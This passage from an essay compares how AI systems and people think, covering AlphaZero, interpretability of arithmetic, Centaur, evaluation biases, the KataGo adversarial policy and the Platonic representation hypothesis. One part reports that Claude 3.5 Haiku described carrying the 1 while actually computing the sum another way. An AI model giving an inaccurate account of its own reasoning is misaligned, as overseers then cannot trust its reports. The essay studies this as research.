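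AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It had learned to judge which moves are worth considering, an ability Bernstein had tried to program. But it still examined far more positions than any person does.

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had also learned the concepts that people use. Chess programmers had already written formulas for many of these, such as a score for how safe the king is. The researchers took concepts from the chess program Stockfish and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They then fitted a simple formula to predict each concept from the network's internal numbers, as Gurnee and Tegmark did to find a map inside Llama-2. They usually used 100,000 positions from human games. If a simple formula can predict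 a concept accurately, the network must contain the information in a fairly accessible form.

The formulas could detect many of the concepts, such as whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. In an earlier version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report a score above 0.75 out of 1 for predicting Stockfish's overall assessment of a position. Many concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then emerged quickly. A second network, trained from scratch, developed in much the same way.

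This is stronger evidence than finding human concepts in a language model, which could have learned them from human text. However, any strong player has to consider whether a queen can be captured, so the overlap may come from the game rather than from a shared way of thinking. The researchers also searched mainly for concepts that people had already found useful. They acknowledge that their method measures correlation, so a network could contain a concept without using it.

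The match was also incomplete. During training, AlphaZero's representation of threats first became more like Stockfish's, then less like it as AlphaZero grew stronger. Some pawn concepts hardly showed up, though the method may have missed them. AlphaZero also did not retrace the history of human opening play, because it began with different openings and tried a greater variety of moves.

One of these differences has a clear cause. The researchers examined the positions where their formula's prediction of Stockfish's assessment was furthest off. In the 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could always take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula for scoring a position can ignore such a capture because its search follows exchanges further before relying on the score. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest. The two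 programs need different concepts because their other parts differ. People's chess concepts presumably also suit the rest of the human mind, which can hold only a few lines of play in memory.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had rejected, and searched for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger throughout the preferred line. They kept a pattern only if examples of it improved another network's play and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

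In one example, White's strongest pieces are near Black's exposed king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to its own back row and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The researchers showed puzzles like this to four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster first solved some alone, then studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, give the share of puzzles on which each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move:

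| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. Nobody took the tests without the teaching, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning to expect a strange answer. The grandmasters also did not learn every concept.

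Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually matter in which kinds of position, and so overlook an idea when it turns up somewhere unusual. AlphaZero has not learned those habits. On this view, much of the strangeness of its play comes from how it combines familiar ideas. But the researchers had discarded any concept that another network could not learn from examples, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts would be beyond people.

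### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nearly everyone learns a standard method of addition at school. To add 36 and 59, a person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The answer is 95.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this sum without writing out any steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they describe two paths that run side by side:

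1. One path deals with rough size. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at "about 92".
2. The other path deals only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The network then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. People explain addition this way, so the model could have learned the explanation from text, but the researchers found that it had calculated the answer differently.

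A person might also use this method on a multiple-choice test, choosing between 85, 94 and 95 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. But most people use it to check a sum they have worked out another way.

The two methods should also lead to different mistakes. A person who forgets to carry will say that 36 and 59 make 85. The model would give the same wrong answer if its estimate were too low, for example 88 instead of 92. Adding 32 and 51 involves no carrying, so a person can't make that mistake, but a bad enough estimate could still lead the model to answer 73 or 93 instead of 83. If a model working without written steps often missed such sums by exactly ten, that would be evidence for the two-path method, even for someone who could not look inside the network.

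Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the last-digit path in texts that never mention addition. In a list of academic references, for example, the model can predict an article's year of publication by adding the journal's volume number to the journal's approximate founding year. The model had evidently learned something more general than answers to sums. However, they report that their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model also dates from 2024, and a newer one that writes out its steps may well carry the 1 on the page like a schoolchild, while using some other method for each small sum.

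### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers can analyse a very small network more completely. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Their numbers wrapped around at 113 instead of 12. Training used less than a third of the possible sums, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right.

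It did this with trigonometry. Each number becomes an angle, and the network combines the angles of the two numbers, a and b. It then gives every possible answer, c, a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over a few values of k

Here p is the number of hours on the clock, and k is the number of turns around the dial needed to go through them all. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either zero or p, so every term in the sum equals 1. A wrong answer may give a term close to 1 for one value of k, but its total is lower once the network adds the terms for the other values.

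To add 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock, let p be 12 and start with k = 1, so that each hour is 30 degrees. Then 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network can't simply add the angles, because it represents each one by its sine and cosine. It multiplies these instead, using a rule from school trigonometry:

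cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 270 and 150 degrees, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees.

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer only just wins, because its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. Adding k = 5, where each hour is 150 degrees, widens the gap:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
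| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Every answer not shown in the table scores 1 or less. Nanda and colleagues checked that their network worked this way by removing parts of its calculation. Removing the values of k it relied on ruined its answers, but removing the others did no harm.

Hardly anyone would add 9 and 5 by multiplying cosines, but the method works for every pair of numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found similar networks that instead use the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 9 and 5, that point is toward 7 o'clock. For 11 and 3, which also add up to 2 on the dial, it is toward 1 o'clock. The two directions form a straight line across the dial, and the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 falls on it. A network can therefore find the answer by identifying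 the line, which resembles a cut across a pizza.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The networks get around this by using several dials with the numbers in different orders. Some networks used a mixture of both methods, and changes to a network's size or design could switch it from one method to the other. So even very similar learners can learn different procedures for the same task.

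Larger models may also use the clock method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, reports that three mid-sized language models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by a version of it. Claude's last-digit path does a similar job, since finding the last digit of a sum amounts to adding on a clock with ten hours.

### Predicting what people will choose

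Researchers often can't trace a procedure in this much detail, so they compare behaviour instead. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In one kind of experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines and gradually learn which pays better.

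The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not trained on. In nearly every experiment, it predicted their choices better than the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task. On average, its predictions were about as good as always giving a 64% probability to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option.

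Binz and colleagues called Centaur a step towards a unified model of human cognition, but critics replied that it could match people's choices without making them in a human way. This may be possible in these experiments because people often repeat their earlier choices, so a system could predict the next one from the previous ten without working out the task. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) by replacing the instructions with an order to always answer "J". A person who read that order would answer "J", but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions.

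Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested whether Centaur has the same limits as people. Most people can repeat a list of about seven digits after hearing it once, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. A model of human memory should fail where people fail, and Centaur had learned to predict people's choices without acquiring the limits that shape them. Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's internal representations predicted human brain activity better than Llama's did. This suggests some similarity in what Centaur and the brain represent, but it doesn't show what each does with the information.

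Centaur may be more useful for finding what psychologists' theories leave out. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and an existing theory did not, and used them to improve the theory. This method works whether or not Centaur's own procedure is human-like, because people can read and test the improved theory.

### Common answers and rare ones

People and machines can also differ in what makes a problem hard. Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better on a task when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task doesn't depend on how likely the answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they tested this with a simple code that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13%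 when it was an unlikely one. Someone who decoded the messages letter by letter with a table would do about equally well on both.

These results are dated, but the effect persisted after GPT-4. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason in steps, it did far better overall, but its accuracy on codes of this type still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. A model that writes and runs a short program to decode the message should avoid this problem, since the program treats every letter the same.

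Given this effect, GPT-4 probably produced its answers partly by decoding the message and partly by guessing what it was likely to say. People do this too. Someone reading bad handwriting guesses the unclear words from the rest of the sentence, and makes more mistakes when the writer says something unexpected. People also tend to accept a bad argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion. So machines and people both do better when the correct answer is a likely one, though possibly on different tasks.

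### How should people judge an unfamiliar method?

GPT-4's poor score on unlikely sentences is a real failure at decoding, but some other failures are weak evidence of whether a system has the ability a test is supposed to measure. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, what it can do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student who knows the subject can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers readily consider that a language model may succeed without competence, but rarely that it may fail despite having it.

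They call the second mistake **auxiliary oversight**, which means treating a failure as proof of incompetence when something else about the test caused it. In their main example, which concerns grammar, researchers can show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better one, or they can measure directly which sentence the model finds more probable. In a study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, the direct measure often gave better results. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill from following it. Many people also speak grammatically without being able to explain the rules.

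Comparisons between people and language models can be unfair, much as biologists' tests of elephants with sticks were. One study found that people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

It can be hard to say which of a test's demands are irrelevant to the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose ABC changes to ABE, and the task is to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Language models could solve many puzzles like this, but they did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet and asked them to use the new order. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb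 and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. A critic could answer that, although counting is not analogy, a general ability should still work with a new alphabet. Researchers can settle this by providing help with counting and seeing whether the difficulty goes away. Webb and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the shuffled puzzles.

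A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as researchers allow. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big to fit. After a few steps it favoured "jars", but with more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model improved its answer without putting intermediate steps into words. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) list five human-derived assumptions that may hold research back, including the beliefs that language models must reason in natural language and that tests designed for people are the right tests for models.

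The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is **mechanistic chauvinism**, or denying that a procedure is real competence just because it differs from the human one. They say that competence depends on how general and flexible the procedure is. A system that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. A network with a general method would be competent, however odd the method. Nanda's clock network meets this standard.

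Under Legg and Hutter's definition, by contrast, a table of answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. The two standards rarely conflict in practice, because a complete table is usually impossible. There are about 80 billion billion ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, so any real table would soon fail on new sums.

One objection is that the human case is the right standard, because human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. This seems right when the question is whether a machine is intelligent. But a psychologist who wants to use a language model as a stand-in for people has good reason to insist that it solve problems as people do, which is why the criticisms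 of Centaur matter.

### Telling a method from a shortcut

A stronger objection is that many unfamiliar procedures are shortcuts that work on ordinary tests but fail on new cases. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, BERT, scored well on the usual test but tended to accept that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". It seemed to rely on whether the two sentences shared words, which had usually given the right answer in its training examples.

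More questions like the training examples would not have exposed this, because the shortcut and real understanding nearly always gave the same answers. The researchers had to guess the shortcut and write sentences on which it would give the wrong answer. Similarly, researchers can test a model that adds on much longer numbers than it is likely to have seen, and test a model that plans by changing the rules.

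Looking inside a network can explain how it should perform on untried problems, which no set of test questions can do. Because Nanda and colleagues worked out their network's formula, they could explain why it should succeed on sums they had not tried. A researcher who knows the pizza method can predict that each dial will be least reliable for numbers on opposite sides. But such explanations and predictions require evidence that the network uses the procedure. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern inside a network that plays no part in its answers. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers may see human concepts in such a pattern because they were looking for them. To guard against this, researchers can remove or change the suspected part and check whether the answers change as predicted.

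Even superhuman performance does not guarantee that a program's method works in every situation. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and is much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses. The attacking program let KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not react to the danger until it was too late, and it lost more than 97% of the games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program without a computer's help.

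A good human player would have noticed the danger to the ring. But KataGo can clearly play Go, since it beats every professional who plays in the ordinary way. People's methods also fail in some cases. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. Psychologists treat this as a clue to how sight works and don't conclude that people can't see. KataGo's failure similarly shows where its method doesn't work, and a fair measure of its skill would count those positions along with the ones it handles better than people do.

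## Must all intelligent minds share a structure with ours?

Even very similar neural networks can learn different ways to add. But minds that differ in such details could still be organised alike on a larger scale, for example by dividing the world into objects or building thoughts out of reusable parts. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that every intelligent mind must share some structure of this kind with people.

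### What people could recognise as a mind

The philosopher Donald Davidson approached the question by asking how anyone could tell what another creature thinks. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he considered someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't tell what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or vice versa. Davidson thought the only way to start was to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

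Suppose a speaker says "plim" whenever it rains. An interpreter who assumes the speaker usually notices the weather can guess that "plim" means "it's raining". Without that assumption, "plim" could just as well mean "it's sunny", said by someone who is wrong every time. Davidson concluded that we have no reason to think a creature has beliefs if no interpretation makes it largely right and consistent.

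The obvious reply is that a mind could exist even if people could not recognise it as one. Thomas Nagel made the point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand relativity or interpret anyone discussing it, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Ordinary adults might be in the same position with some other kind of mind.

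Davidson could answer that "mind" is a word for things people can interpret, so a mind that nobody could interpret even in principle is an empty idea. That would make his claim true largely by definition. Under a behavioural definition, a system that achieved goals in many environments would be intelligent even if nobody could say what it believed. Observers would still have to work out its goals, so a weaker version of Davidson's point survives. For example, some of AlphaZero's moves would puzzle most players, but they know it is trying to win.

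Even in its strongest form, the argument establishes little about how a mind works inside. Davidson's interpreter relies on the speaker's words, actions and surroundings, and two minds could reach the same true beliefs by different procedures. Davidson also held that creatures without language have no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* points out that if animals have no beliefs and every cognitive system has them, then psychologists should not be studying animals at all. That conclusion is hard to accept given what researchers have learned from experiments on crows.

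### Thoughts with parts

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for a more specific structure in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this property of thought systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to say one sentence without being able to say any related one. People who know a language don't learn it sentence by sentence, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of thinking.

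Fodor and Pylyshyn explained it by saying that thoughts have parts. If a mind has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a way to put them in order, it can think either that John loves Mary or that Mary loves John. A neural network didn't seem to guarantee this, since a designer could give it a unit for one thought and none for the other. If a network turned out to be reliably systematic, they would say it was just a way of building a symbol system, as a computer's circuits are.

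For a long time, experiments seemed to support them. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "run twice" into actions. One network saw "twice" with other verbs during training, but saw "jump" only as a one-word command. It got only about 1% of longer commands containing "jump" right.

Five years later, the same two researchers reported a much better result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). People and a network had to work out a tiny made-up language from a few examples. Someone who learns that "dax" is a red circle, "dax fep" is three red circles and "zup" is a yellow circle can infer that "zup fep" is three yellow circles. The 25 people in the study answered correctly about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%. It was a standard type of network with no built-in rules for combining symbols.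 The researchers had changed the training, so that the network practised on many thousands of such languages, each with different rules.

The network also made the kinds of mistakes people make, but this is weak evidence of a shared method because the researchers had included typical human mistakes in its training. It failed completely on a separate test that required longer outputs than any it had been trained on. Still, the study shows that a network can acquire a good deal of systematicity without anyone building it in.

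Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about structure may survive, because the network may have learned to use something like symbols. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, 2023) reports some evidence of this in language models. The researchers gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in one city and Bob in another. The models seemed to attach matching internal markers to each person and the right city. When the researchers altered the markers, the models gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that thought requires roughly this kind of structure, with separate parts and a way of tying them together.

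But language models are not systematic about everything. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but correctly named the celebrities from their parents only 33% of the time. It could reverse a relation stated in its prompt, so the difficulty was in recalling what it had learned. People have a mild version of the same problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. Perfect systematicity is therefore too strict a requirement for intelligence, even if some ability to recombine parts is necessary.

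### Should engineers build the knowledge in?

Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed a longer list of ingredients in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). Young children already expect objects to persist when out of sight and people to act on their goals. The researchers thought machines needed similar "start-up software" for physics and psychology. They also thought machines needed causal models that explain how things happen and ways to combine old concepts into new ones.

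They illustrated the need for it with Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A well-known network had practised for about 924 hours and the person it was compared with for two, yet the network scored less than a tenth as much. People could also pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, as soon as someone suggested it, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

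Lake and his colleagues did not insist that the knowledge be innate, as long as the system had it early and used it to learn. They were describing how to make machines that learn like people, so their argument applies to all intelligence only if we also assume that no other kind of learning would get as far.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disputed the value of building human knowledge into AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He thought researchers had repeatedly programmed their own understanding of a subject into a machine, which helped at first. But as computation got cheaper, general methods that could use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better. His examples included chess and speech recognition. In speech recognition, statistical systems outperformed those that contained expert knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

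The evidence since 2019 mostly supports him. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of the video network that learned to control a robot arm. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as an object disappearing behind a screen. On one set of tests, its predictions were further off for the impossible video 98% of the time, much as infants look longer at such events. Its designers had not built in the idea of an object. Even a version trained on only a week's worth of video did better than chance.

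Other programs have learned to play video games from about two hours of practice. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues described in 2021, did better than people on a typical game in its test set, although it still did badly on Frostbite. It learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. So Lake and his colleagues may have been right that a good learner needs a model of how the world works, and Sutton may have been right that engineers don't have to write that model.

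Language models are a less clear example of Sutton's lesson than they seem, because they are general learners that use huge amounts of computation, but much of what they know comes from human text. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself questioned whether they illustrate the lesson.

### Minsky's search through tiny programs

Marvin Minsky thought that any intelligent mind would find some of the same ideas as people, even without learning from them. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people could probably talk to intelligent beings from another planet, because both sides would have limited space, time and materials, and would have had to find efficient ways to use them.

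Minsky expected aliens to have ideas of objects, causes and goals, partly because he could see no alternative that would be as easy to evolve. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about a quadrillion. A creature that treated each scene as a single whole would never see the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can apply what it learned about one river to the next. Similarly, a creature that can split a hard problem into smaller goals can use the same mental machinery on each.

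His other argument came from an experiment he had done with his student Daniel Bobrow. They went through the simplest possible computer programs one by one, using machines of the kind that Alan Turing had described in 1936. A Turing machine moves along a tape of symbols and follows a short table of rules. One tiny machine might have these two:

- If the square contains a 1, move right.
- If the square is blank, write a 1.

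Starting on a row of three 1s, this machine counts by moving to the end, adding a fourth 1, moving past it, adding a fifth, and so on forever. If the second rule is "move left" instead, the machine steps back onto the last 1, moves right onto the blank, and repeats these two steps endlessly.

Minsky and Bobrow looked at a few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps endlessly. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a row of symbols by one. Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will find counting long before anything that resembles counting but works differently. He called this the sparseness principle.

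Arithmetic is also hard to change. Minsky suggested trying to leave out the number 4. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent, the only change is that the numbers have new names. Someone could instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, but then 6 is the same as 0, and 4 plus 5 is 3. Minsky thought such a system was useless for keeping track of real things.

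Huygens had no argument of this kind, about which procedures a mind is likely to find, when he claimed that reason on other planets must work as it does here. But which programs count as simple depends on the kind of machine, and on a machine that worked with pictures or continuous quantities, something other than counting might be easiest to find. The experiment also covered only a few thousand Turing machines, a small sample of even the simple ones. In one standard way of listing them, there are 20,736 machines with two internal states and nearly 17 million with three.

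Minsky was also too quick to dismiss numbers that wrap around. Such numbers would be useless by themselves for counting sheep, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit path uses them, and they work well alongside a rough estimate. A mind can therefore share arithmetic with people and still do it in a way that would surprise them.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations. He also thought it might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are concerned with survival and controlling their surroundings. He warned that people are poor judges of which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, seems easy because the brain does the difficult part without their noticing.

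### The space of possible minds

Other writers start from the variety of minds that could exist. The philosopher Aaron Sloman named the subject in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). He thought there were many divisions between things with minds and things without them, rather than a single line or a smooth scale, because a creature can have some abilities without others. He also thought that a design is good or bad only for a particular set of demands. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan includes the animals that have lived on Earth, creatures that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrials and every AI that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Yampolskiy treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many.

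Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this picture in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). He argues that all human minds fit into "a tiny little dot" because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much in design. Two AI designs, he suggests, might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He then considers every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of these, and each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that some mind has a certain property to be true.

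Yudkowsky used this to warn against assuming that any mind would do what we imagine we would do. It is sound as a warning. It is also a serious problem for anyone who claims that *all* intelligent minds must share some feature, because a single exception would refute the claim.

But the size of Yudkowsky's space does not guarantee that it contains an exception, because limits of the kind Minsky described can rule out whole regions of it. For example, no mind of a trillion bits can store a table of the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Every mind in the space that can add any such pair on its own must therefore have some more general method, however many such minds there are.

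The number of possible minds is also a poor guide to which ones people will meet. Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but nearly everyone continues it with 10. Evolution and training likewise produce very few of the possible designs, and they may produce similar ones repeatedly. Octopus eyes and human eyes evolved separately, yet both have a lens that focuses light onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, because that is a good way to form a sharp image. Insects have compound eyes with many small lenses, so more than one design works. To find out how strongly learning favours certain designs, researchers have to compare minds that actually developed, and neural networks provide many examples.

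### Are neural networks converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh, Cheung and two colleagues at MIT, claims that neural networks are becoming more alike as they improve. It proposes that networks with different designs, training and kinds of data are approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, so networks that learn from either might end up with similar representations.

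To compare a network that processes images with one that processes text, the researchers used pictures and their captions. They looked up which pictures each image network placed closest together and which captions each language model placed closest together. Their measure is the average share of these nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Here is an invented example with five items and one neighbour each:

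| Item | Nearest to its picture | Nearest to its caption | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Basketball | Banana | No |
| Banana | Orange | Orange | Yes |
| Basketball | Orange | Dog | No |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | Cat | Cat | Yes |

The image network groups the orange with the basketball because they look alike, while the language model groups the orange with another fruit. Three of the five neighbours match, so the score is 0.6.

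Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text tended to have representations more similar to those of image networks. Among 78 image networks, those that could do more kinds of tasks had more similar representations. The researchers suggest that this similarity arises because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

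They also have a proof, though only for an idealised world. Imagine a learner that has to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. For one common type of learner, the best solution is to measure how similar two things are, apart from a constant, by

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

which compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If two events each happen 10% of the time, they should coincide 1% of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 5% of the time, the ratio is 5 and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. As long as each event has exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures and words, so both learners arrive at the same similarities.

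The real world does not meet this condition. As Huh and colleagues admit, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description contains everything a person sees in a solar eclipse. They found that longer, more detailed captions increased the agreement between language models and image networks, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem. Even so, the highest agreement in their main comparison was only 0.16 out of 1.

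### How much of the agreement is chance?

A score means little unless we know what unrelated networks would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected score by chance is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and k is the number of neighbours. For the five items above, that is 0.25. But if the captions were randomly reassigned to the pictures, about 18% of the possible arrangements would score 0.6 or higher, so the example is no evidence that the two networks agree.

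Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, so their score of 0.16 is about 16 times higher than chance would give, but the networks still disagree about most neighbours.

Many researchers use less reliable measures that compare all the distances between items at once, which can make larger networks look more alike than they are. A wider network represents each item with more numbers, which leaves more room for accidental resemblance when there are few items. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, while two of 40 layers allow 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to match well by chance.

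Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items many times, finding the best match each time, and counting only the agreement that exceeded nearly all the shuffled results. They tested 204 pairs of image and language networks. On a common measure of overall distances, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better networks seem to match more closely in which items they represent as similar, but there is little evidence that they match in how far apart they place items.

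*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extends the comparison from 1,024 pictures to as many as a million and finds that the link between language ability and agreement gets weaker. This makes sense, because the nearest neighbour of a dog picture among a thousand pictures may just be another dog. A million pictures include many dogs, so the networks have to agree about finer details, such as breed or posture.

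Researchers also dispute what agreement between networks would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that separately trained networks organize their representations similarly but finds the appeal to Plato unmotivated. It points out that a probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't literally converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. If a network responds in the same way to horses and to cows seen at dusk, its response might stand for horses, in which case responding to the cows is a mistake, or for anything that is either a horse or a cow at dusk. Even perfect agreement between two networks would not settle which of these the response stands for.

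A bigger difficulty for the question about minds is that people chose nearly all the data. They took the photographs, chose what to centre in the frame, and wrote the captions. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to make AI human-like and favour designs that run well on existing chips. Networks could agree for any of these reasons, even if their shared way of representing the world is not the only good one.

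### A workspace inside a language model

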